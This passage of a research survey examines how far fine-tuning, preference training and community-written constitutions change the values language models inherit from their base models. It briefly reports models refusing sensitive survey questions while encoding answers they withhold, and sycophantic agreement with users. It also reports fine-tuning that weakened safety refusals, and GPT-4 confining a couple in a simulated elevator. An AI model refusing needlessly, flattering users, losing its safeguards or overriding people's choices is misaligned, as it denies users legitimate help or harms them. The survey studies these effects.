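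Another reason not to treat 100,000 preference pairs as the number needed to change a model's values is that these pairs were general-purpose, not selected to correct a lean towards agency or communion. Targeted training may need far fewer examples, as a different experiment in the same paper shows. To check their measurements, the researchers fine-tuned the small Gemma model on 360 question-and-answer pairs in which the best thing in the world was one of ten words such as obedience, duty and tradition. The model then answered all nine unseen test questions with one of those ten words. This was an easy test, because the questions were close rewordings of the training ones, but the result suggests that an inherited lean lasts mainly because the community's data don't address it, which fits the earlier point about organ donation.

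The two routes of inheritance can add up. Suppose the base model's leanings cause the reward model to estimate the community's support for B at 60 percent when it is really 70 percent. Training then multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 7/3, and the version that started at 10 percent ends at 14 percent instead of 21. A builder who borrows a finished reward model may also bring in leanings from a second company, for instance by using a Llama-based reward model to train a version of Qwen.

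### The same data on different bases

Word rankings don't show whether a model also inherits its trade-offs. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), using a grid much like the one used earlier to define independence. They trained a Qwen and a Llama chat checkpoint on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods, eight combinations in all.

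Murthy and colleagues studied the trade-off between honesty and kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt includes the number of stars the expert would really give the cake, and the model chooses what the expert says from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers fitted these choices to an established account of polite speech in people, which estimates how much weight a speaker gives to conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about one or the other.

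On both base models, a dataset designed around truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on information, and one that emphasised harmlessness raised the weight on the listener's feelings. But Qwen remained more informative than Llama whichever dataset it was trained on. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the profiles did not converge after that. This is close to the pattern the formula predicts, in which the community's data shifts every version from a starting point set by the base model.

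The exception was the balance between truth and kindness that the models projected to the listener, which ended near the same value in all four combinations trained with a separate reward model. All four used the same reward model, which may have pulled the two base models together, but Murthy and colleagues ran too few combinations to establish this. They also trained for a single pass through the data, and say only that the base model "may have an outsized impact".

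Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a similar pattern in cognitive biases, such as choosing a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate over an identical one with a 10 percent death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination. Then they scored the resulting models on 32 biases and checked which ones resembled each other.

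Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by data scored 0.028. Even the higher score is low, so the base left a recognisable pattern but didn't determine each bias. Changing only the random seed altered some biases considerably. Grouping by base also scored higher than grouping by data in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two public datasets.

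OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so their pretraining text may not be the whole explanation. As in the reward-model runs, the instruction data were general-purpose, so these experiments show what happens to a leaning when nobody tries to change it. That is the case for most questions a community version will be asked.

### Drifting back

A community might change a model's answers and then lose the change as builders keep training the model on new data, such as code or medical text. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argued that such further training tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, which they called elasticity.

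Ji and colleagues explain this by the relative size of the datasets. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text, and a model with limited capacity does best overall by compressing its largest dataset well. They derive that when new data disturb a model, its fit to each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiff spring, which represents the pretraining text, much less than the soft one. If MiniMax-M3 did train on about 100 trillion tokens, then on this account new data would damage humain-m3's fit to its trillion Arabic tokens about a hundred times as much as its fit to the original text, and would damage its fit to a few thousand example answers far more.

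To test whether models resist change, the researchers saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models. They then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the margin ranged from substantial (0.159 against 0.202) to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721).

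To test for elasticity, the tendency of a model to return to its earlier behavior after further training, researchers trained Gemma and Llama 2 models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples saw their safety or positivity scores fall faster at first, then more slowly. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Because the second dataset taught the reverse of the first, some fall was inevitable, so the evidence for elasticity is the speed and shape of the fall.

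The derivation also treats the model as if it trained on all its datasets together, but real training uses them in order, and more recent data can have more influence. Ji and colleagues note that they relied on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and that cost kept them from tracking models through all of pretraining and later training.

Later work supports part of this account. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on harmless instructions. They compared examples that required the largest changes to the weights with more moderate ones. Training on the first group left the models closer to their pretrained versions (a distance of 0.14 against 0.18 for Qwen, and 0.51 against 0.68 for Llama). Many examples in that group were short-answer tasks, which clashed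 with the long answers the chat models had learned to give. So the drift exists, but it depends on which examples a builder adds as well as how many. The researchers also checked whether these examples pushed the weights directly back towards their pretrained values, but they found only modest correlations and describe that evidence as preliminary.

The same experiments suggest that a community version keeps some inherited traits more reliably than others. Training Qwen on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that got past its safety training from 2.1 to 12.7 percent. A builder who starts from a chat checkpoint may therefore accidentally remove some of the maker's refusals, while leanings from pretraining remain.

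Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, dispute the explanation for why models spring back more than the fact that they do. In their analysis, the force pulling a model back depends on how strongly it currently shows a behaviour and how narrow its range of answers is. The size of the pretraining data doesn't appear in the equation. The pull also works in both directions, so a model trained to behave badly is easy to reverse too. If they are right, a model can spring back even if its pretrained state isn't a special resting point.

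Their account has more encouraging consequences for a community. Narrow, repetitive training data make the rebound stronger, so varied examples should last better. Earlier training also leaves a trace after the behaviour has faded. In tests on safety, sentiment and general misbehaviour, models relearned a lost behaviour faster than they had first learned it. A builder who saves the community's examples and trains on them again after each update may keep most of the behaviour.

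### How superficial is later training?

Many sceptics of community versions rely, knowingly or not, on the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after turning a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. They concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when answering people. If that also held for values, a community that adapts a finished model could change little more than its style.

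Other researchers found different evidence for the view that later training only selects a format. Some adapted models by changing a tiny fraction of the weights, and others got a pretrained model to follow instructions using only a well-designed prompt. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning data, which shouldn't happen if that view is right. The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely.

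Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measurable definition based on the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task when it has access to the pretrained model. That length includes any examples, prompts or extra weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model.

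For mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were sometimes enough for strong results, which supports the hypothesis. But with a pretrained-only model, the best performance usually took megabytes or even gigabytes. Starting from a model that had gone through later training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. Later training therefore contributed a lot, even if the abilities it drew on came from pretraining.

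A newer study, *Represented but misread* (2026), separates the information a model represents internally from the information it uses to answer. It finds that the hypothesis describes how models represent a text, but not the model as a whole, because later training changes how the model uses that information. In some models, less of the information was available at the point where the answer begins.

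None of this work measured values, and findings about abilities are weaker evidence about values than they appear. An adaptation that takes up few kilobytes can still reverse a model's decision. The instruction "When a daughter and her parents disagree, give the parents' view more weight" takes up less than a hundred bytes, and a model that followed it consistently would give different advice to thousands of families without needing any new knowledge. The 151 kilobytes that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report would hold roughly 25,000 words of plain English, more than enough for a community to state its positions on a long list of conflicts. It is harder to get the model to apply those positions to conflicts that the list leaves out.

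## What later training can change

Opponents of the inheritance view argue that a pretrained-only model has no settled values to pass on. It has learned to continue text by priests, atheists, lawyers and teenagers, and it can continue a conversation about the daughter's scholarship in any of their voices. It answers as one consistent speaker only after someone trains it on example answers. On this view, the people who write those examples set the model's values, and a community that writes its own can replace the values an earlier developer set.

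### How example answers set a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Value Drifts* by saving copies of models throughout their later training and asking each copy the same questions. They started from four pretrained-only models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Their 550 questions cover 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92 percent of them.

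They fine-tuned the models on one of two public datasets, both meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and they used the English part, about 256,000 examples. Alpaca contains about 47,000 tasks with answers by an older OpenAI model. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the same model's neutrality (0.01) but raised its support for immigration by 0.15.

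In each case the model picked up the slant of its examples. Of the WildChat examples that touched on the test topics, 72.3 percent were neutral, while 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both datasets. A community that uses either dataset to teach its model conversation therefore also imports stances from OpenAI, which may have had nothing to do with the base model.

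Preference optimization on ordinary data changed much less. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models further on two popular preference datasets, the models' stances mostly stayed where fine-tuning had left them. The researchers call the change minimal, which slightly understates it. On climate change, one method raised support by 0.27, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

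The preference pairs explain most of this. The preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. A rater's choice between them shows which is better written, so the model learns little about which side to take.

To check this explanation, the researchers collected 9,453 prompts and had another model write two answers to each, one in favour of a position and one against. They trained the smallest Llama model to prefer one side or the other, using three methods:

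- Direct preference optimization raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were the preferred ones. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only partway, because it had seldom opposed immigration before. This is what the reward formula predicts, since it multiplies the starting model's probabilities.
- The classic method, with a separate reward model, moved support by 0.02 at most. Weakening the penalty for leaving the starting model allowed larger changes.
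- SimPO, a newer method, makes no comparison with the starting model, yet it raised support by only 0.15. It largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

The SimPO result shows that a model can stay near its starting point even when nothing in the training objective keeps it there. The more useful finding for a community is that these 9,453 contrasting pairs moved the model's stance on immigration further than about 60,000 pairs from one of the ordinary datasets did. Raters will teach a model more about family duty by comparing an answer that sides with the daughter to one that sides with her parents than by comparing two polite versions of the same advice.

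The study measures stances on public controversies, and much of the WildChat effect is a habit of not taking sides, which some people would call a value and others a manner. The study also provides little evidence of how a model would weigh two values against each other in a situation its examples never covered.

### Base and chat versions of the same model

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares pretrained-only models with their chat versions, using seven pairs from companies in the United States, France and China, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models read short accounts of conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. The researchers rotated countries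 through both roles. A model that picks the same country for both questions isn't expressing a preference, so they kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which reversing the question usually reversed the answer.

Preference scores here are log-odds, where 0 means no preference and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base scored −0.15 on favouring China, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. The lean persisted when the test used invented countries, where Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and "Bretherland" lowest. Telling the model to answer as neutrally as possible only reduced the score from +3.09 to +1.37 on one version of the question.

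The other six pairs are weaker evidence. All three Western models moved away from China during later training, and the Chinese models Baichuan and GLM moved towards it, but Yi, also Chinese, moved slightly away. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. Counting Qwen, six of the seven models moved in the direction their maker's nationality would suggest, but if each were equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would turn up about one time in eight.

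Even Qwen's lean depended on the form of the question. When Bladon and Bent had the models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's log-odds fell to +0.84, and it picked China barely more often than the other country. The +2.91 is therefore a better measure of a snap choice than of the advice a user would read. The language of the question also mattered, at least for the French model Mistral, whose score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. That comparison is shaky because Mistral put only 9 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers in English, but it is still a reason to test a community version in the community's language.

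The main uncertainty is which biases the base models already had. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a multiple-choice test may miss some of a base model's biases, and that later training may bring out such a bias instead of creating it. They argue that Qwen is a good case for later training having created the bias, because its base model put nearly all its probability on the two answers and split it almost evenly. This shows that the base model could handle the format, but it may still have had associations with China that would appear in longer text. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where the preferences of Chinese developers are probably strongest.

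The comparison also does not show which step of later training caused the difference, or whether anyone at Alibaba intended it. Training for helpfulness or caution could have shifted the model's view of countries as a side effect.

Results on party politics follow the same pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites earlier work in which most chat models leaned left on political tests while their base versions were comparatively neutral. The same doubt about what the base models might hold applies to these results.

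Research on sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's stated opinion, suggests that both explanations can be partly right. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows 29 models from pretraining to release and records which questions each one gives way on. The base model's pattern had almost nothing in common with the released model's (a median similarity of 0.03, where 1 is identical). In two model families, similarity to the released model rose to between 0.39 and 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning, and to between 0.78 and 0.97 after direct preference optimization.

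Yet *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the parts of Llama 3.1 that carry a user's opinion into the answer already exist after pretraining, and that later training amplifies them. So pretraining can create the mechanism for a behaviour while later training determines when it appears. A preference for China or for obedience to parents could develop in the same way, although sycophancy itself isn't a cultural value.

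### Opinions a model encodes but does not state

Later training can also stop a model from stating opinions it has learned to represent. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It singled out 29 of the 864 questions, on subjects that safety training commonly targets, including homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. The models had to answer on the survey's own scale. Depending on the prompt, they answered with no stated identity, as a national of the country, or as an observer predicting what an average national would say.

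A refusal leaves no answer to compare with the survey, but the model still calculates a probability for every token it could have written, including the numbers on the scale. The researchers took the probabilities of those numbers at the start of the refusal, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated the average answer. They scored it by its distance from the country's survey average, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the opposite end of the scale.

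On the 29 sensitive questions, the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690 on average, and the hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718. The difference is small, but the hidden answers scored higher for 19 of the 23 models that had been through alignment training. Zahraei and colleagues sorted the questions into three groups. On 11, models suppressed the country's opinion, often declining to answer although what they encoded was close to the survey. On nine, mostly about gender equality, they misrepresented it, answering readily but incorrectly. The remaining nine showed little of either problem.

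A builder has to treat suppressed and misrepresented opinions differently. A model that suppresses an opinion already has the information, and the community has to decide whether the model should state it. The community may prefer that it doesn't, for instance if the majority view is that a husband may hit his wife. If the model misrepresents an opinion, training it to state opinions more readily would only spread the error, and the builder needs local data to correct the model.

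The suppression appears to come from later training. In OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, the refusal rate on sensitive questions was 9.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6 percent after direct preference optimization and 35.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there. A builder who starts from a finished chat checkpoint gets those refusals too. But training a model domestically doesn't prevent them. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM had the widest gap between refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions, 37.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 11.5 for instruction-tuned models. That may reflect its developers' own caution as much as anything they borrowed.

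These estimates are reliable only as averages, because relabelling the answer options changed the results for individual questions. The questions that models refuse also differ from the ones they answer, which could account for part of the 0.028 gap. When the researchers widened the sensitive set to 222 questions, the average advantage of the hidden answers disappeared. They take this to mean that suppression is confined to the few subjects that safety training targets directly.

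Some of what the models encode also doesn't distinguish between countries. When the prompts were in Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English, although the surveys show differences among those countries. And a model that correctly encodes what Algerians think doesn't necessarily decide as Algerians would. The study shows what models encode about local opinion, which is necessary but not sufficient for sharing a community's values.

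### Training aimed at particular values

Several experiments from 2026 trained models directly on the answers or preferences of particular groups. They show that a small amount of data can change a model, though often in unintended ways.

Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three chat models one question from the World Values Survey, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. The models answered as 63 kinds of people, defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. Czolgowski and Iyasele then measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from that of real respondents, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (all the model's answers at one end and all the respondents' at the other). One of the models was the Polish Bielik, but the survey wave didn't cover Poland, so they used Slovakia instead.

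Qwen 3, the Chinese model, did worst on Chinese respondents. More than half of them answered 1, but Qwen 3 usually answered 7 or 8 on their behalf. The earlier Qwen 2.5 had favoured China in international disputes, so a model family can favour a country while getting its people's answers wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik on the five groups it had represented worst, all of them American. They used 1,180 example answers to survey questions on subjects other than religion, and the training took under 14 minutes. On the question about God, the distance fell by an average of 16.8 percent for those five groups, and by 10.4 percent for Slovak groups, who are about as religious as Americans. It rose by 50.2 percent for Chinese groups, and the five groups Bielik now represented worst were all older Chinese people.

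Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned something general about how Americans answer surveys. But the side effects suggest it may simply have learned to give higher numbers to everyone. Training Qwen 3 on five Chinese groups with the same method moved its answers further from four of them and closer to American groups. Qwen was a smaller model with a larger initial error, so the reason for the failure isn't clear, and a single question can't show whether either result would hold for other values.

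Training on a country's majority could push a model further from a minority that it used to represent reasonably well, which would be more serious than the Polish model Bielik misjudging Chinese pensioners. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on the most common survey answers of 50 groups within Singapore, defined by one or two of sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They then tested the models on 48 combinations left out of the training, such as Malays aged 25 to 34. Average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 62.4 percent. SEA-LION, the Southeast Asian community model, was the most accurate of the seven before fine-tuning, at 53.0 percent, and reached 64.2 percent afterward.

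All groups gained on average, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on a measure that counts how far off each wrong answer is. Using each group's most common answer as the target also discards the views of members who disagree.

Fine-tuning made the models much better at picking the right number on a scale, but it barely improved how they explained their views in their own words. To test these explanations, Tan and colleagues had a judge model compare each one with an answer from GPT-4.1 and decide which was closer to the group's recorded values. Fine-tuning raised the models' win rate by only 2.2 percentage points, and several of the changes for individual models were within the range of chance.

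#### The effect of the starting point

Those two studies used only chat models. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, compared models at different stages of training. They chose 15 traits a model can show in conversation, such as honesty, empathy, justice and humour. From four existing preference datasets, they selected pairs in which only one answer showed the trait and made that answer the preferred one. They then trained a separate version of each model for each trait, using direct preference optimization with a small LoRA add-on. Each version wrote 6,360 texts on political issues, and another model identified the values expressed in them. They also tried asking for the trait in the system prompt, with and without the training.

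| Share of texts showing the intended value (%) | No change | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained-only | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| Mistral, pretrained-only | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Mistral, chat | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |
| OLMo 2, pretrained-only | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| OLMo 2, chat | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

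Training alone noticeably changed the pretrained-only models but had little effect on the chat models. The chat models responded strongly to a written instruction, which had no effect on the pretrained-only models. An operator can remove or rewrite an instruction at any time, so a community version that gets most of its character from one could easily lose that character.

Later training can still change a chat model's values. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics with 200 slanted answers, and another experiment shifted Bielik's with 1,180. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Unlike direct preference optimization, this method has no built-in comparison with the starting model. Arora and colleagues also trained a very small add-on, and their pairs of answers came from general-purpose datasets, where the two answers could differ in many other ways.

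Related traits tended to change together. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation more often, and models trained for justice expressed more fairness. Training for any of the 15 traits, even the undesirable ones, made the models more likely to validate whatever the user said. A community that trains for respect towards elders might therefore also get a model that agrees too readily with its users.

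#### One community or many

If communities value mostly the same things, a model trained on all of them together should do nearly as well as a separate model for each. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, including groups for historians, gamers and socialists. The models had to distinguish comments in a community's top 5 percent by votes from those in its bottom 70 percent. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random popular comment above a random unpopular one, so guessing gives 0.5.

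The best model scored 0.73 when the researchers trained it on all 15 communities together and 0.74 on average when they trained a separate copy for each. Simpler models gained between 0.01 and 0.04 from separate training. Local data may be more useful than these small gains suggest, because each separate copy learned from at most about 4,000 comments, while the pooled model learned from about 60,000.

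Prompting did worse than either, with GPT-4o reaching at most 0.62 even when given a description of the community and the comment being replied to. Two small chat models that Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned on the task reached 0.70 and 0.71 with the same context. Without special prompting, general chat models rejected more than 80 percent of the comments that communities had voted up, often because the comments were short, made jokes or contained swearing.

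Votes are an imperfect record of values because early comments collect more of them, and the data come from 2016 and 2017. The models also only judged what other people had written and didn't give advice themselves. The result is most relevant to reward models, which judge responses during preference optimization. It suggests that a community can train a useful model of its own preferences from a few thousand examples, instead of relying on an off-the-shelf model that would reflect someone else's.

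### How both sets of findings can be true

The evidence for inheritance and the evidence for replacement mostly come from different comparisons. Christian and colleagues trained two base models on the same data and measured the gap that remained, while Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base model on different data and measured how far it moved. Both effects can be large at once. If a community's examples raise support for a policy by 0.30 in each of two base models that began 0.20 apart, both models have shifted but the 0.20 gap remains. Murthy and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they trained Qwen and Llama on the same preference data.

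The studies also tested different kinds of values. Later training had its clearest effects on explicit stances, such as whether to support immigration or which country to side with. Such a stance is visible in a single answer, so the people who write or rate examples can hardly avoid teaching one. The inherited leanings were harder to notice, such as a slight preference for words about freedom over words about love, or a tendency to be swayed by how a medical risk is worded. These leanings don't make any single answer look wrong, and nobody writes examples to correct them.

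The daughter's case falls between these. A community can easily teach a model what to say about her, but it can't list every conflict in which the same priorities should apply. The experiments offer little evidence on how far such teaching carries over to unlisted conflicts. The closest is the open-ended test in Singapore, where training had the least effect.

How directly training data bear on a value matters more than the amount of data, as Christian and colleagues' small set of targeted examples suggested and the contrasting pairs on immigration also showed. In both bodies of evidence, a leaning persists until training data oppose it, and then it can change quickly. Bielik's Chinese respondents show the risk of relying on this, because training heavily on one group's answers can displace everyone else's.

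A project's starting point matters most in judging what it can expect from later training. Bhatia and colleagues began with pretrained-only models, and Arora and colleagues also found that training alone had a noticeable effect on such models. Many community projects begin with a chat checkpoint instead. If later training sets a model's stances, the original maker has already set them before such a project begins, so the finding that supporters of community versions like to cite counts against their case. A team that adapted the Qwen 2.5 chat model would start with a lean of +2.91 towards China, compared with near zero for the base model.

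Starting from the pretrained-only version does not fully free a model from its developer's influence. The differences that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma were already present before any later training. The team would also have to teach the model to converse, which takes tens of thousands of examples on subjects ranging from recipes to tax forms. Few communities can write that many, and those that fill the gap with a dataset such as WildChat will get another company's stances.

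## Constitutions written by communities

A community that cannot write tens of thousands of example answers can probably still write two pages of principles. In constitutional training, a language model uses those principles, called a constitution, to generate most of the training data. Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to make the principles behind a model's behaviour easier to see, and to be able to change them without collecting new human ratings each time.

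### From principles to training data

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training a model with a constitution. In the first, a model trained to follow instructions, even harmful ones, answers a large set of difficult prompts. A copy of the model criticises each answer against one principle drawn at random from the constitution, and the original model rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. They repeat this several times, each with a new principle. The builders then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.

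In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle. The judge can be a separate model or another copy of the fine-tuned one. The judge's choices replace human ratings in preference optimization.

Suppose a community's constitution includes "Choose the answer that shows the most respect for elders." A 27-year-old woman writes that her parents have arranged a marriage she doesn't want, and asks what to tell them. The model's first answer is that the decision is hers and she owes them no reasons. A critic that takes respect to mean courtesy might suggest that she still refuse, but thank her parents, tell them in private and avoid shaming them in front of relatives. A critic that takes respect to mean deference might suggest that she meet the man and give her parents' judgement real weight before deciding.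 Both revisions follow the principle, and its wording gives no reason to prefer either.

The community's constitution may also not cover cases where the elders disagree, such as when a grandmother takes the young woman's side. Models can fill gaps like this in surprising ways. In one experiment, GPT-4 ran an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a virus lockdown, GPT-4 shut them in the elevator to keep them safe.

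When principles conflict, even more depends on the judge. In an invented example, the constitution also protects an adult's freedom to choose whom to marry, and the training draws the two principles equally often. The judge has to choose between two polite answers, one supporting the woman's refusal and one urging her to defer. Under the freedom principle, it picks the supportive answer 90 percent of the time. Under the elders principle, a judge that interprets respect as courtesy finds little difference between the answers and picks the supportive one 50 percent of the time, while one that interprets respect as deference does so 10 percent of the time.

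| Invented example: share of choices supporting her refusal | Freedom principle | Elders principle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads respect as courtesy | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Judge reads respect as deference | 90% | 10% | 50% |

With the first judge, training pushes the model towards supporting her. With the second, the two answers earn the same reward, so by the formula for preference optimization the model keeps its original leaning. The community then gets the base model's answer, even though it wrote two principles about the case.

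When a community adapts Llama and also uses Llama as critic and judge, the base model influences the result in two ways, through the initial answers and through how it interprets the principles. A reward model can similarly introduce its own biases.

### The same principle, read by different models

He and colleagues measured how much judgments of compliance with a constitution depend on which model interprets it. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude as rules, then had five chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families decide whether answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On two of those, including a rule about equality and protection from discrimination, this happened in more than 85 percent of the conversations.

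These figures overstate the disagreement, because a conversation counts even if only one of the five models dissents. If each model independently departed from a shared reading in only 13 percent of conversations, about half of the conversations would have a dissenter. For 85 percent to have one, each model would have to depart in about 32 percent, which is a high rate for a rule about equality.

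The models also differed in how literally they read the rules. He and colleagues compared each model's ordinary verdicts with its verdicts when told to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. All five models usually read broadly. One of the exceptions was a rule against harming or offending any non-Western cultural tradition, which most of them read narrowly. A non-Western community that borrowed this rule might find that it protects less than expected.

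A second study, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), used pairs of answers, as constitutional training does. It examined principles that models had inferred from existing preference data. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they chose the same answer 72.2 percent of the time. A model that judged the same material twice chose the same answer only 80.5 percent of the time. So of the roughly 28 percentage points of disagreement between models, about 20 could be ordinary inconsistency and the other 8 come from using a different model.

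Eight points is a modest average effect, but the effect may be larger when values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models disagree systematically in scenarios that force a choice between principles. It traced many of the sharpest disagreements to problems in the document OpenAI publishes to govern its models' behaviour.

He and colleagues took the five most disputed rules and told the five models acting as judges which method of interpretation to use, borrowing twelve methods from American law. Most of these instructions reduced disagreement, though the best method depended on the rule. Rewriting vague rules also reduced disagreement. But these experiments measured only whether the models agreed with one another, and the models could all agree on a reading that the community would reject.

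### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known controlled test of a public constitution. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region and had at least heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

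After removing duplicates, nonsense and statements that couldn't be implemented through training, the researchers had 275 statements left. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement scored 0.81 if 90 percent of each group agreed, and 0.38 if 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other agreed. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72.

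This scoring stops a large group from imposing its principles on a smaller one. It also leaves out the questions that most divide the groups. If half of a community thought the young woman should defer to her parents and half thought she shouldn't, no principle that settled her case would be included.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version focused more on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers merged repeated ideas in the public version, whereas Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times. Training draws principles at random, so repeating an idea gives it extra weight.

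Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining, the human feedback on helpfulness and the random seeds. The two models scored 72.3 and 72.4 percent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 and 85.2 percent on school mathematics. People who talked to both found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large difference on disability.

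The two models had the same political leanings. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model's to those of every political group, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. But it was more willing to answer questions about factual controversies. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

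Changing only the text measurably affected the model, mostly its bias and when it would take a position. The lack of political change is weak evidence about what a constitution can do, because the two texts shared half their ideas and neither was meant to make the model more conservative or more liberal. Both models were also trained on the same harmful prompts, which the researchers had not adapted to the public's principles. A constitution from Riyadh or Jakarta might differ far more from Anthropic's and have a larger effect.

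The experiment also used only one base model, so it shows the effect of changing the community's input but not whether the public constitution would have produced a similar model on a different base. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is where a base model's influence is likely to be strongest.

### Whether models follow each principle

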